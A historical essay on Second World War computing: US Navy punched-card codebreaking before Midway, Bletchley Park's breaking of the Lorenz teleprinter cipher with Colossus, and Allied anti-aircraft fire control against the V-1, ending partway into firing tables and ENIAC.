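The US Navy had used punched cards for codebreaking since the autumn of 1932. Its codebreakers had faced a new code and a new cipher at once, which was too much to handle by hand. According to *Famous First Facts*, the first installation consisted of two card punches, a sorter and a machine that tabulated and printed. The NSA credits Thomas Dyer, who later worked in Hawaii, with developing procedures for using such machines to sort through possible solutions.

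Callimahos explains in *An Introduction to IBM Methods in Cryptanalysis* that the holes in each card set up electrical circuits as the card passed through a machine. For a code like JN-25, clerks could punch each cipher group on a card along with its message number and position. The machines then sorted the cards to bring identical groups together and printed the results. If two groups appeared the same distance apart in two messages, the messages might be using the same part of the table.

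Machines could also check guesses, though a person still had to make a plausible one. Moody (1994) recalled how codebreakers attacked a five-digit code of this general kind. They guessed how a message began, looked up the code groups for those words and subtracted them from the cipher text. Then they telephoned the resulting table numbers to a room where staff used IBM machines to check them against a "hit table".

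The US Navy's punched-card machines were adapted office equipment, and Burke, in *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document*, says its codebreakers began the war with only a handful of tabulators. A faster electronic device that Vannevar Bush had built for them in 1938 was unreliable. Military History Now's *U.S. Navy Codebreakers* (2021) emphasises the few people who worked out the messages by hand. Punched cards saved them a great deal of labour, but the American advantage at Midway depended much less on special machinery than Bletchley's advantage over Enigma did.

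More people and better communication also helped. Oleson (2021), in *The Breaking of JN-25 and its Impact in the War Against Japan*, notes that the navy had few codebreakers before the war and gave priority to Japanese diplomatic messages. According to the U.S. Navy, Hypo, the codebreaking station in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort, was allowed to work on the current version of JN-25 only after Pearl Harbor. The stations then began exchanging newly recovered code groups and table numbers by radio instead of air mail.

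### Finding "AF"

In March 1942 partly readable messages began to mention a place the Japanese called "AF". Codebreakers in the Philippines identified it as Midway that month, and the stations in Hawaii and Australia agreed. *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 1993), a study for the NSA, shows that some analysts in Washington remained unsure. Their suggestions included Samoa, Hawaii and the American west coast.

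In the well-known account of how the navy confirmed that AF meant Midway, the base there sent an uncoded radio message saying that it was short of fresh water. The Japanese intercepted it and reported that AF was short of water. Parker found no direct evidence that anyone ordered the trick, but he quotes the intercepted Japanese report, which the station in Australia published on 22 May.

The trick probably mattered less to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, than popular accounts suggest. By 16 May he and Admiral King, the head of the navy in Washington, largely agreed that Midway was a target. On 18 May Nimitz told his carriers to hurry back to Pearl Harbor. The Japanese report on 22 May confirmed a decision he had already made, though it helped end the argument in Washington.

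On 25 May Hypo broke the separate cipher that hid dates. Rochefort could then predict attacks on the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. On 27 May the Japanese changed the cipher for JN-25, and almost all new messages became unreadable. If they had changed it a few weeks earlier, Nimitz might not have learned the plan in time.

Nimitz never had complete information. On 26 May he told King that his stations were intercepting about 60 per cent of possible messages and decoding about 40 per cent of those, which comes to roughly a quarter of the total. But he called radio intelligence his only source of information about the coming attack. The British in North Africa could still use aircraft and field intelligence if they lost Ultra, but Nimitz had no comparable way to discover Japan's plan.

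Not everyone acted on this intelligence. General Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, thought Nimitz should prepare for what the Japanese could do, such as attack Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is. Admiral Theobald, who commanded the naval force defending Alaska, suspected the messages were a deception and put his main force 400 miles south of its base on Kodiak Island. The Japanese then bombed the American base at Dutch Harbor as predicted.

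### The battle

Japan assigned 129 warships and submarines to the Midway and Aleutian operations, and the United States had 73. But Yamamoto had spread his ships widely, and two large carriers were unavailable after the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. Parker gives these numbers for the forces actually at Midway on 4 June:

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4 | 3 |
| Escorts | 17 | 22 |
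| Aircraft on carriers | 229 | 234 |
| Other aircraft | 17 seaplanes | 110 on Midway |

Codebreaking let Nimitz bring his carriers to the right place, but the fight was nearly even partly because Yamamoto's plan dispersed his forces. The Americans also nearly had to fight without their third carrier, the *Yorktown*, which reached Pearl Harbor damaged on 27 May and sailed again on 30 May after hurried repairs.

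The Japanese had some warning too. Their radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent and suspected that an American force was at sea. Yamamoto did not pass this on to Vice-Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers approaching Midway. Parker suggests that Yamamoto either assumed Nagumo had heard it from Tokyo or did not want to break radio silence.

The decrypts did not give the exact position of Nagumo's carriers, which the Americans still had to find and hit. They indicated that he would launch his aircraft 50 miles north-west of Midway, but an American patrol plane reported them 150 miles out. The codebreakers had also failed to locate Yamamoto's own force of battleships.

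The first American attacks failed with heavy losses. Nagumo had ordered crews to rearm aircraft for another strike on Midway, then changed his orders when he learned that American ships were nearby. Lieutenant Commander Wade McClusky, leading dive-bombers from the *Enterprise*, did not find the Japanese carriers where he expected them. He kept searching although his aircraft were running low on fuel, and he followed a lone Japanese destroyer to the carriers.

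At about 10:20 American dive-bombers attacked and set fires on three of the four carriers that soon left them beyond saving. Later that day the Americans found and fatally damaged the fourth. They lost the *Yorktown*, which Japanese aircraft crippled and a submarine then torpedoed.

The intelligence gave Nimitz a good chance to win but did not guarantee it. If McClusky had turned back, or if the Japanese had found the American carriers earlier, Nimitz could have won a much smaller victory or even lost with the same intelligence.

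### Was Midway the turning point?

Codebreaking was very likely decisive at Midway. General Marshall, the head of the US Army, said that without it the American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place". That is plausible, because in mid-May the carriers were in the South Pacific and planners in Washington expected Japan's next major offensive near Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. Without the decrypts, the carriers would probably have arrived after the opening attack on Midway, with Yamamoto's forces waiting for them.

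Midway did not decide the Pacific war in a day. Japan still had all its battleships and the two large carriers that had missed the battle, and the fighting lasted another three years. The Americans' access to JN-25 was also insecure. On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the Japanese plan, and on 15 August the Japanese changed their main naval cipher again, after only about two months. The navy's codebreakers blamed the article, but Parker thinks nobody knows whether the Japanese had understood the article's significance.

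American shipyards would probably have produced a similar shift in power later. In the summer of 1940, before Pearl Harbor, Congress authorised expanding the navy by 11 per cent and then by 70 per cent. The first of the large *Essex*-class carriers entered service at the end of 1942, and the navy had seventeen of them by the time Japan surrendered. Even if Japan had kept the four carriers it lost at Midway and sunk all three American ones, it could not have matched American construction for long.

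In October 1940 Yamamoto told Japan's prime minister that in a war with the United States he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in the years after that. Japan's leaders hoped to avoid a long war by making the United States accept a negotiated peace. If the Americans had lost Midway and their carriers, they would have been under more pressure to negotiate, but it seems unlikely that they would have settled so soon after Pearl Harbor, with a much larger fleet already under construction.

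## Colossus and the German teleprinter cipher, 1942–1945

The codebreakers behind the victory at Midway worked mostly by hand and with adapted office machines. In Europe, Bletchley Park used purpose-built electronic machines against Tunny, the cipher that protected the German army's most important radio messages. Operators at German headquarters typed these messages on teleprinters, which send each letter as a group of electrical pulses. An attachment from the Lorenz company enciphered the pulses as the operator typed, and another deciphered them at the receiving end, so neither operator handled the cipher text.

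Most Enigma messages passed between units at army level or below. Tunny linked armies and army groups with Berlin, and Hinsley says it carried orders, intentions and assessments "of the highest strategic value". Copeland's *Colossus* dates the first link, between Berlin and Greece, to June 1941. By the Normandy landings the British knew of 26 links and had named each after a sea creature, such as Jellyfish for Berlin–Paris.

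### Twelve wheels

A teleprinter represents each letter by five signals, each of them on or off. If 1 stands for a pulse and 0 for no pulse, M is 00111. The Lorenz machine produced an extra letter of its own, say N, and compared it with M signal by signal. It sent 0 where the two matched and 1 where they differed:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
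| Message letter, M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra letter, N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Letter sent, T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding N to T in the same way gives M again, so the receiver only needed a machine that produced the same extra letters in the same order.

Those letters came from twelve wheels. Each had between 23 and 61 pins around its rim, and the operator could make any pin active or inactive, so a turning wheel produced a repeating pattern of 1s and 0s. The wheels formed three groups:

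- **Chi wheels.** These five wheels, one for each signal, moved forward one place with every letter. They had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 pins.
- **Psi wheels.** Five more wheels added a second pattern. They either all moved forward together or all stood still.
- **Motor wheels.** Two wheels controlled when the psi wheels moved.

To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pin patterns of all twelve wheels and the starting position of each wheel. They called finding the patterns "wheel breaking" and finding the positions "wheel setting". Until the summer of 1944 the Germans generally kept the chi and psi patterns for at least a month, so breaking them once helped with many messages. The starting positions changed with every message, which made wheel setting the larger job.

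### Reconstructing a machine nobody had seen

On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters, and the receiver asked him to repeat it. The operator reset his cipher machine's wheels to the same starting positions and typed the message again, with abbreviations and other small changes. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park noticed that both transmissions began with the same twelve unenciphered letters, which showed the receiver how to set his wheels.

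John Tiltman, an experienced army codebreaker, added the two cipher texts together. The extra letters cancelled out, much as the table numbers did when the Germans attacked British naval codes, and left a mixture of the two German texts. If he guessed a word in one text, he could work out the letters at the same place in the other. Guessing *geheim* ("secret"), for example, produced "eratta", part of *militaerattache*. Tiltman took ten days to separate the texts. If the operator had repeated the message exactly, Bletchley would have learned nothing from it.

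Tiltman could now add the German text to the cipher text and recover about 4,000 of the machine's extra letters. In January 1942 Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, studied only the first of the five signals in each letter. He deduced that it was the sum of two patterns, one from a wheel that always moved and one from a wheel that sometimes paused. His colleagues then helped him work out the rest of the machine. Bletchley reconstructed the Lorenz machine from one mistake by an operator, without the kind of captured equipment and codebooks it had relied on to get into naval Enigma.

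### What Bletchley read before Colossus

In July 1942 Turing devised a way to find the wheel patterns by hand from pairs of messages with the same starting positions. The codebreaker guessed a point where the psi wheels had stood still, so any change in the extra letters there must have come from the chi wheels. Since the patterns repeated every 41 places on the first chi wheel, every 31 on the second and so on, one correct guess filled in about 85 signals over a stretch of 500 letters. Wrong guesses eventually led to contradictions.

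Operators were still transmitting the starting positions, so a section under Major Ralph Tester was able to use this method to read nearly every message from July to October 1942. Once it had broken a month's patterns, it could decrypt messages within a few hours of interception. Then the Germans began taking the starting positions from a book. Tester's section now depended on finding pairs, which became rarer during 1943.

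One of the best-known Tunny decrypts from this leaner period is an assessment of Soviet forces around Kursk, which Field Marshal von Weichs sent to the army high command on 25 April 1943. Germany was planning an offensive there. British analysts deduced that the Germans would attack a bulge in the Soviet line from north and south, and London warned Stalin on 30 April without revealing the source. When the Germans attacked in July, they met strong defences, and Hitler called off the offensive after little more than a week.

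Copeland connects the Soviet defences at Kursk with London's warning, but the Soviets had begun reinforcing the area before the warning came. In the decrypted message, von Weichs said the build-up had already been apparent in reports from March and mid-April. The decrypt may have helped the Soviets plan, but it is weak evidence that reading Tunny decided the battle, in which Colossus played no part.

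At the end of May 1943, Bletchley also began regularly reading messages on the link between Berlin and Field Marshal Kesselring, the German commander in Italy. Its first machine for attacking Tunny solved a test message about two weeks later. The machines greatly increased how much Tunny traffic Bletchley could read, but it had already read some very important messages without them.

### Tutte's statistical method

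In November 1942 Tutte found a way to set the chi wheels without a pair of messages. He looked at the changes between successive signals instead of the signals themselves. For example, the sequence 0110 becomes 101, where 1 marks a change and 0 marks no change. The psi wheels contributed no change when they stood still, so this method removed part of their effect.

Tutte added the first two signals of each letter together and then took the changes. The same rule of addition gives

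cipher change = message change + chi change + psi change.

The psi change was 0 about 70 per cent of the time. The message change was 0 about 60 per cent of the time, partly because operators tended to press certain keys twice. The cipher change equals the chi change whenever the other two terms are both 0 or both 1. If they are independent, this happens with probability

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

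At a wrong starting position, the two should agree only about half the time. The codebreaker therefore had to try each starting position of the first two chi wheels, count the agreements and look for an unusually high score. These wheels had 41 and 31 pins, so there were 41 × 31 = 1,271 positions to try. Trying all five chi wheels at once would have meant

41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23 ≈ 22 million positions.

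After finding the first two, the codebreakers set the other three in similar, shorter searches.

A difference of four percentage points is enough to identify the right position if the message is long. With 5,000 characters, the right position should score about 2,700, while a typical wrong one scores about 2,500 and the highest-scoring wrong one is expected to reach about 2,610. With 1,000 characters, the right position should score about 540, but about seven wrong ones would probably score at least as high by chance.

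For the longer message, the search takes about 6.4 million comparisons. A clerk who made one every second would need 74 days without a break. Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician who took charge of mechanising the work, reportedly estimated that a long message would take several hundred years. That seems far too high for the first two wheels, but even 74 days was impractical for routine work.

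### Heath Robinson and the two versions of Colossus

Newman's first machine, Heath Robinson, was named after a cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated contraptions. It read two loops of punched paper tape, one with the message and one with the chi patterns. *Colossus* (Priestley and Haigh 2019), a technical guide to the machines, explains how operators chose loop lengths with no common factor. Each time the message tape went round, the chi tape was at a new starting position, so the machine could try every position without stopping.

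Electronic circuits combined the signals and counted the agreements with the help of slower relays. A page from the codebreakers' wartime report on the Codes and Ciphers website describes four electronic stages that each divided the count by two, so the relays only had to respond to every sixteenth count. The tapes caused worse trouble because they stretched, tore and slipped out of step with each other.

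Colossus replaced the second tape with valves that generated the wheel patterns electronically. With only the message tape left, there was nothing to keep in step, and the tape could run faster. The first Colossus had about 1,600 valves. The second version had about 2,400 and tested five starting positions each time the tape went round. For a 5,000-character message, ignoring the short gap where the tape joined, the times for the first two wheels were:

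| Machine | Characters a second | Positions tested at once | One pass | All 1,271 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Robinson | up to 2,000 | 1 | 2.5 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Colossus 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 second | 21 minutes |
| Colossus 2 | 5,000 | 5 | 1 second | just over 4 minutes |

The later machines still read the tape at 5,000 characters a second. The often-quoted figure of 25,000 counts each character five times. Tutte's shortcut mattered more than the increase in speed, because without it even Colossus 2 would have needed 51 days to try all 22 million positions.

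In March 1944, Newman reported that Colossus was handling about 15 messages a day, while each working Robinson handled only one. Colossus ran its tape only two and a half times as fast as a Robinson, so much of the improvement must have come from its reliability and from not having to prepare a long second tape. Bletchley had originally ordered 24 machines like Heath Robinson, which at one message a day each would together have handled fewer messages than two Colossi of the first type.

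Colossus usually found the starting positions of the chi wheels. Tester's section then found the other wheels' starting positions by hand and decrypted the message by typing the cipher text into a replica of the Lorenz machine. Colossus sped up the slowest stage of this process, but the stages before and after it still depended on people.

### Flowers and his institutions

In the familiar story, Tommy Flowers of the Post Office built Colossus almost alone after Bletchley rejected his idea. Randell wrote in 1980 that Flowers failed to get Bletchley's support and turned to Gordon Radley, the director of the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill. Copeland likewise describes Flowers working on his own initiative, though with Radley's backing and some encouragement from Newman. Flowers recalled that Bletchley was not interested until it saw Colossus working.

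Haigh and Priestley looked for letters and memos from the time and found a planned programme:

- **February 1943.** The Chiefs of Staff instructed the Post Office to provide "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for mechanising the attack on Tunny.
- **March 1943.** Newman called Flowers's proposal "basically the right sort of approach". He wanted the simpler tape machine first but was pleased that Dollis Hill would pursue both.
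- **June 1943.** The parts of Heath Robinson came together at Bletchley, and within two days the machine had solved a test message.
- **Autumn 1943.** Colossus became the main project at Dollis Hill. The engineers had already developed its tape reader, logic circuits and counters for the Robinsons, so most of the new work was on the electronic wheels.
- **January 1944.** Colossus reached Bletchley on 18 January and did its first job on 5 February.

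These records are hard to reconcile with the story that Bletchley rejected Colossus or did not expect it. In March 1943 Newman predicted that it would process 50 messages a day, compared with six to eight on the simpler machine, and in November he was planning for its arrival. Later memories are also less reliable than papers from the time. Flowers always said that Colossus was working at Bletchley in December 1943, but his diary shows that it was still in his laboratory in mid-January.

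However, Haigh and Priestley found no mention of Colossus in Bletchley's files between April and October 1943, so Newman may have largely left Flowers alone for those months, as Copeland says. The official report of 1945, which three of the codebreakers wrote, also credits the idea entirely to Flowers. It was later published as *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015). The British government kept the report secret until 2000, so Randell, working long before then, had to rely on interviews.

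Haigh and Priestley think Flowers and later historians mistakenly linked Colossus to a quarrel that actually took place over the bombes. In 1943 Flowers argued with other engineers about using valves in the faster machines for Enigma, and Bletchley eventually excluded him from most of that work. Their account explains Flowers's memory of hostility to electronics without assuming that he made it up.

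American failures support the argument that institutions mattered. A US Army team spent two years on a machine called Freak, which also combined electronic counters with paper tape, but its counters never worked reliably. Bell Laboratories had excellent engineers and built a million-dollar relay machine for Enigma, but the machine accomplished little because the British would not share their methods while Bell was designing it. At Dollis Hill, by contrast, engineers who were used to making telephone equipment run unattended worked closely with the people who knew how to break the cipher.

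Colossus also needed months of adjustment. Many of its valves failed at first, and in late February 1944 an American observer said it was continually under repair. At the end of March it was still not in full operation, though Bletchley expected it to be "shortly".

Colossus nevertheless arrived at a good time. In December 1943 the Germans had started widely using a device that made the extra letters depend partly on the message itself. Two messages with the same starting positions no longer had the same extra letters, so the old hand method failed. Copeland says that Colossus immediately doubled output and that Newman's machines became essential to all work on Tunny.

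Bletchley ordered eight more Colossi on 1 May 1944, in addition to those Dollis Hill was already building. The number in service grew as follows:

| Date | Colossi |
|---|---|
| February 1944 | 1 |
| June 1944 | 2 |
| December 1944 | 7 |
| May 1945 | 10, with an eleventh nearly ready |

Newman's section began with one codebreaker, two engineers and 16 Wrens. Spartacus Educational's *Colossus Computer* gives later figures of about 20 codebreakers, six engineers and 273 Wrens. The engineer count may be low, since Haigh and Priestley mention around fifteen Post Office technicians who assembled and maintained the machines.

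### Preparing for Normandy

Copeland writes that Colossus provided "an unparalleled window" on German preparations from early 1944. Ultra was valuable before the landings, but the Allies made one of their largest changes of plan without it. In January 1944 they doubled the length of the invasion front and enlarged the assault force after learning that German strength in the west was growing. Hinsley says this information came from the resistance, agents, captured documents and air photographs.

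Ultra contributed more from March, when Bletchley broke the Tunny link to Rundstedt, the commander in the west. In the second half of May, decrypts showed that the Germans were sending reinforcements to Normandy and the Cherbourg peninsula, so the Allies changed their plans for Utah beach, at the western end of the invasion front, before the landings. They also learned from decrypts where the Germans were laying mines, how they meant to use their U-boats, and how short they were of fuel and men.

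Two gaps in the Allies' otherwise accurate list of German divisions show how much such information mattered. The Allies knew the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area but not exactly where it was, and Hinsley considers this the decisive reason they failed to take Caen in the first two days. They also did not expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division on the coast, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. The Allies still held the beaches, so neither gap decided the outcome of the landings, but more such gaps could have been much more dangerous.

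It is harder to say how much of this knowledge came from Colossus. Bletchley broke Rundstedt's link when the hand method no longer worked, so machines were probably essential to reading it. But Hinsley considers the Tunny decrypts together with decrypts of German air force messages and of messages from Japanese diplomats in Berlin, and does not estimate how much each contributed. Whether the Allies could have landed in 1944 without any of these decrypts is a question about Ultra as a whole.

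### The decrypt shown to Eisenhower

Flowers made a much more specific claim about the landings, which xirdalium's *we go tomorrow* quotes from a 2006 book. On 5 June, he said, a courier from Bletchley interrupted Eisenhower's staff conference with a message that Colossus had helped to break. In it, Hitler told Rommel that the imminent Allied landing in Normandy would be a feint and that he was not to move any troops, because the real invasion would come near the Channel ports five days later. Eisenhower handed the paper back and said, "We go tomorrow."

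There are good reasons to doubt this story:

- **The weather explains the decision.** *What's the context* (2014), a British government history blog, says Eisenhower gave the order at dawn on 5 June after hearing that the weather would otherwise cause another two weeks' delay.
- **The Germans did not expect the landings that day.** Hinsley says they remained "radically uncertain" about the place and time, and that decrypts showed the landings had achieved tactical surprise. That would be strange if Hitler had just warned Rommel about Normandy.
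- **Bletchley probably could not have read the order.** Rundstedt's Tunny link, the obvious route for such a message, was unreadable by the time of the landings.
- **The quotation has no firm source.** Rives (2014), in *OK, We'll Go*, describes Eisenhower's words as a mystery that persists despite everything written about the invasion.

Flowers was an engineer, and it is unclear how he would have known what happened at the conference. He misremembered when Colossus reached Bletchley, which is another reason for caution.

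The University of Waterloo's *Changing the course of history* gives a milder version, from the historian Richard Fletcher. In his account, Eisenhower knew from Tunny that Hitler expected the main invasion at the Pas de Calais, and wanted to land before Hitler discovered the deception. Tunny decrypts did help show that the deception was working, although the German reinforcements sent to Normandy in May show that it was not working completely. This version also does not establish that a decrypt determined the invasion date.

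### After the landings

Colossus 2 started work on 1 June, but it did not prevent a 48-hour gap in army decrypts when the landings began. The most useful decrypts over the next few days came from air force Enigma, which codebreakers broke using bombes rather than Colossus. On 10 June these decrypts revealed the location of the headquarters of the main German armoured force in the west, and Allied aircraft destroyed it the same day. On 12 June they warned the Americans of a counter-attack near Carentan, which the Americans repulsed. Hinsley calls both the armoured force and the counter-attack serious threats to the bridgehead. If he is right, Enigma decrypts were more important than Tunny decrypts in securing it.

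Colossus became more important to reading Tunny that August, when the Germans began changing all the wheel patterns every day, too often for anyone to find them by hand. Colossus 2 had a panel for breaking patterns, and Bletchley eventually assigned three machines to this work. Without them, Bletchley would probably have been unable to read most of the traffic.

But the value of the decrypts did not grow with the number of machines. Hinsley thinks Ultra was never as useful after the break-out from Normandy as it had been until then. In September 1944 the Allies failed to capture the bridge at Arnhem, in the Netherlands, and in December, when Bletchley had about seven Colossi, the Germans surprised them in the Ardennes. Hinsley believes the Allies might have avoided both setbacks if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

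## Computing for guns, bombs and calculation, 1940–1946

Colossus could take hours over a message because the orders in it often stayed useful for days, but a gun crew firing at an aircraft had only seconds. Germany, Britain and the United States all entered the war with mechanical computers for aiming guns, so the Allies could gain a lead only by building much better ones.

### Where to aim

An anti-aircraft shell takes several seconds to reach its target, so the crew must aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. That position depends on the shell's flight time, which in turn depends on how far away the position is. A computer can solve this by guessing the flight time and correcting the guess.

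The V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London from June 1944, flew at about 380 miles an hour, or 557 feet a second. Suppose one is 15,000 feet away and heading straight for a gun whose shells average 2,000 feet a second. Ignoring height, gravity and the slowing of the shell, the calculation goes like this:

| Guess for the shell's flight | V-1's distance by then | Time the shell needs to get there |
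|---|---|---|
| 7.50 seconds | 10,820 feet | 5.41 seconds |
| 5.41 seconds | 11,985 feet | 5.99 seconds |
| 5.99 seconds | 11,660 feet | 5.83 seconds |
| 5.83 seconds | 11,750 feet | 5.88 seconds |

The calculation converges on 5.87 seconds, during which the V-1 travels about 3,270 feet. A shell set to burst at the V-1's original position would explode about 4,200 feet behind it.

The machine that did this was called a director in the United States and a predictor in Britain. It also had to work out the target's speed by comparing positions, and small errors in those positions caused much larger errors in the prediction. If two positions one second apart are wrong by 15 feet relative to each other, the speed is wrong by 15 feet a second and the prediction by about 88 feet. Comparing positions five seconds apart cuts the prediction error to about 18 feet, but then the director needs five seconds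 of tracking before it can predict, and it responds slowly if the target turns.

### The director, the radar and the fuze

*Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control systems, describes how American engineers worked on these problems. Bell Telephone Laboratories' M-9 director represented quantities by voltages instead of by turning shafts. It used the same method of calculation as the Sperry company's mechanical director, because the army wanted it in production quickly. Bell then built a director that was about twice as accurate and reached an answer two to three times as fast. The army never adopted it, since the M-9 was already in production.

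The M-9 was more accurate than the instruments that supplied the target's position, so the next improvement had to come from radar. In September 1940 a British mission had shown the Americans the cavity magnetron, a valve that produced powerful radio waves only ten centimetres long. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to develop the SCR-584 radar, whose narrow beam swept around a small cone thirty times a second. If the target was off the centre of the cone, the radar used the echo to control motors that turned the aerial until the target was central again. The SCR-584 could follow an aircraft to within a twentieth of a degree, which is about 13 feet at a distance of 15,000 feet.

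The proximity fuze removed another source of error. With an ordinary time fuze, the crew had to set the moment of the burst before firing, and a mistake of a tenth of a second put the burst 200 feet too near or too far. The new fuze contained a tiny radio set that detonated the shell when it came close to the target.

Together, the equipment worked as follows:

1. Operators chose a target on the SCR-584's screen, and the radar then followed it automatically.
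2. The radar sent the target's direction, height angle and distance to the M-9.
3. The M-9 predicted the meeting point and calculated where to point the guns.
4. Powered drives moved the guns while the crew loaded and fired.
5. The fuze burst the shell near the target, which made up for small errors in the prediction.

The system still needed skilled people. Bell engineers who visited batteries in the summer of 1944 complained that operators had to choose among too many sources of information about the target's position. The M-9 also calculated where to aim as if the target would fly straight and level. Bomber crews soon learned not to fly that way, but the V-1, which had no crew, kept to its course.

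### The guns against the V-1

At first the guns did badly against the V-1, which should have been an easy target. Germany launched 244 V-1s overnight on 15–16 June; the defences brought down 33, and 70 landed on London, according to *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal. Air Marshal Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, explained the difficulty in his official report, printed in The London Gazette (1948). V-1s flew too high and fast for light guns, but so low that they crossed a heavy gun's field of view before its crew could work the radar and predictor and turn the gun by hand.

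Guns and fighters were also getting in each other's way. Fighters chased V-1s into the gun belt south-east of London, and gunners either held their fire or shot at their own side. On 13 July, Hill decided to move all the guns to the coast. He acted without asking the Air Ministry, which told him he would be personally responsible for the result. The heavy guns were in action there by dawn on 17 July, and much of the 23,000-strong force that served the heavy and light guns was there too.

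The radar worked better on the coast, where echoes from the ground interfered less. Crews could also use proximity fuzes there, which were too dangerous to fire over towns and villages. Hill's report and other official figures from the time allow a rough week-by-week account:

| Period (1944) | Result |
|---|---|
| Late June | Fighters brought down about 30% of V-1s, guns and balloons 8–10%; over half of those that crossed the coast reached London |
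| First week from 17 July | Guns brought down 17% of V-1s that entered their belt; 204 of 473 reached London in the first six days |
| Second week | Little more than a quarter reached London |
| Third week | Guns had a higher success rate than fighters for the first time |
| Mid-August | Defences brought down half to three-quarters, whatever the weather |
| Last week of August | Guns brought down 74% of V-1s that entered their belt |
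| 28 August | Defences brought down 90 of 97, with 65 falling to guns; four reached London |

Over the longer periods that Mindell compares, the guns shot down 343 V-1s (10 per cent of the attack) between 18 June and 17 July, and 1,286 (34 per cent) from then until the end of August. He credits all of these to "automated guns", which overstates the new system's role. Hill says the SCR-584 and the better predictors began to arrive only in late June, and crews had to train before they could use them on any scale.

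The move to the coast explains some of the improvement, but not the rise in the guns' success rate from 17 to 74 per cent after they had moved. Training, the new radar, the new predictors and the proximity fuze must account for most of that rise, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Hill thought the radar and predictors contributed "very largely". *Cruise Missile Defense 101*, an article in the magazine *The National Interest*, says crews fired about 2,500 shells for each V-1 they shot down in the early weeks and only 100 by August. If so, each shell became 25 times as effective, a bigger change than the success rates suggest.

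Results elsewhere strengthen the case for the equipment. From October the same combination defended the Belgian port of Antwerp, where the defences destroyed over 70 per cent of the more than 2,500 V-1s that threatened the vital area. In Britain, from September to mid-January, guns brought down 321 of the 576 V-1s that got past the fighters and ships at sea, although Germany was by then launching them from aircraft, at night and often at only 1,000 feet.

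If the guns had continued to bring down only 10 per cent of V-1s after mid-July, about 900 more would have got past them by the end of August. If half of those had reached London and each had killed about 2.6 people, the average for V-1s that reached the city, over a thousand more people would have died. This rough estimate is probably too high, because fighters would have caught some of the extra V-1s and many Londoners had left the city by August.

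The main V-1 attack stopped at the beginning of September because Allied armies captured the launching areas in northern France, not because of the guns. Hill doubted that Germany would have gained anything decisive even if every V-1 had hit its target, and he noted that supplies kept flowing across the Channel throughout. Better fire control saved many lives in London but probably had little effect on the war in France.

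### Why it could not stop the V-2

At 6.40 p.m. on 8 September a V-2 rocket struck Chiswick, in west London, and killed three people. Two days earlier the Vice-Chiefs of Staff had said that London need no longer expect rocket attacks, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of Britain's official history. The V-2 climbed above the atmosphere and fell much faster than sound.

The V-2 took less than five minutes to fly from Holland to London. Near the ground it was still travelling at about 2,600 feet a second, so it fell the last 30,000 feet in perhaps fifteen seconds. In that time a battery would have had to find it, predict its path and get a shell to the right place. The rocket would travel nearly three miles in the 5.87 seconds of the earlier example, and the guns could not fire a second time if they missed.

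General Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed filling the rocket's path with shell fragments instead. In March 1945 a panel of scientists estimated that 400 shells would have at best a one in thirty chance of hitting a rocket. At that rate, the guns would have needed about 12,000 shells per hit. The Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea on 30 March, three days after the last rocket fell.

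Radar could sometimes track a V-2, but at such long range it could not locate the launching point accurately. Dutch observers near The Hague helped more by reporting launches almost as they happened. V-2s killed 2,724 people in Britain, and Hill attributed their limited effect mainly to poor accuracy and a low rate of fire. The Germans escaped the Allied lead in fire control by using a weapon that the guns could not hit, although they could not end that lead by changing a procedure, as they had done with Shark.

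### The Norden bombsight

The United States had high hopes for another aiming computer, the Norden bombsight. A bomb dropped from 20,000 feet takes about 35 seconds to fall. If the aircraft is moving over the ground at 200 miles an hour, the bomb travels nearly two miles forward in that time, so the crew must release it well before they reach the target.

The bombardier entered the aircraft's height and airspeed and the type of bomb, then adjusted the sight until its telescope stayed fixed on the target. The sight's gears used those adjustments to calculate the aircraft's ground speed and sideways drift. The sight could steer the aircraft through the autopilot and release the bombs automatically. Its supporters claimed it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet.

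In combat it was far less accurate. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the results, reported in 1945 that only about 20 per cent of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, a circle of 72 acres. If the misses followed a bell curve, half the bombs fell more than about 1,760 feet away. The share falling within 1,000 feet rose during the war and reached 70 per cent in February 1945.

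Bombs missed mainly for reasons other than the bombsight's arithmetic. The bombardier had to see the target, and cloud and smoke often hid it. An error of five miles an hour in ground speed moved the bomb by more than 250 feet, and the sight could not measure winds below the aircraft. German guns made it dangerous to fly straight and level while the bombardier adjusted the sight. Most American bombers also released their bombs when the leader of their formation did, so the bombs landed in a pattern at least as wide as the formation.

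The Norden bombsight gave the United States little lead. A spy at the Norden factory had passed drawings to Germany before the war, and German bombers used a comparable sight of their own.

### Firing tables and ENIAC

Army gunners aiming at targets on the ground used printed firing tables, which showed how high to raise the barrel for each distance and how to correct for wind, temperature and other conditions. No simple formula gives a shell's path, because air resistance depends on the shell's speed, which changes throughout its flight. Calculating the path meant working out the forces on the shell from its position and speed at one moment, using them to find its position and speed a fraction of a second later, and repeating this until the shell landed.

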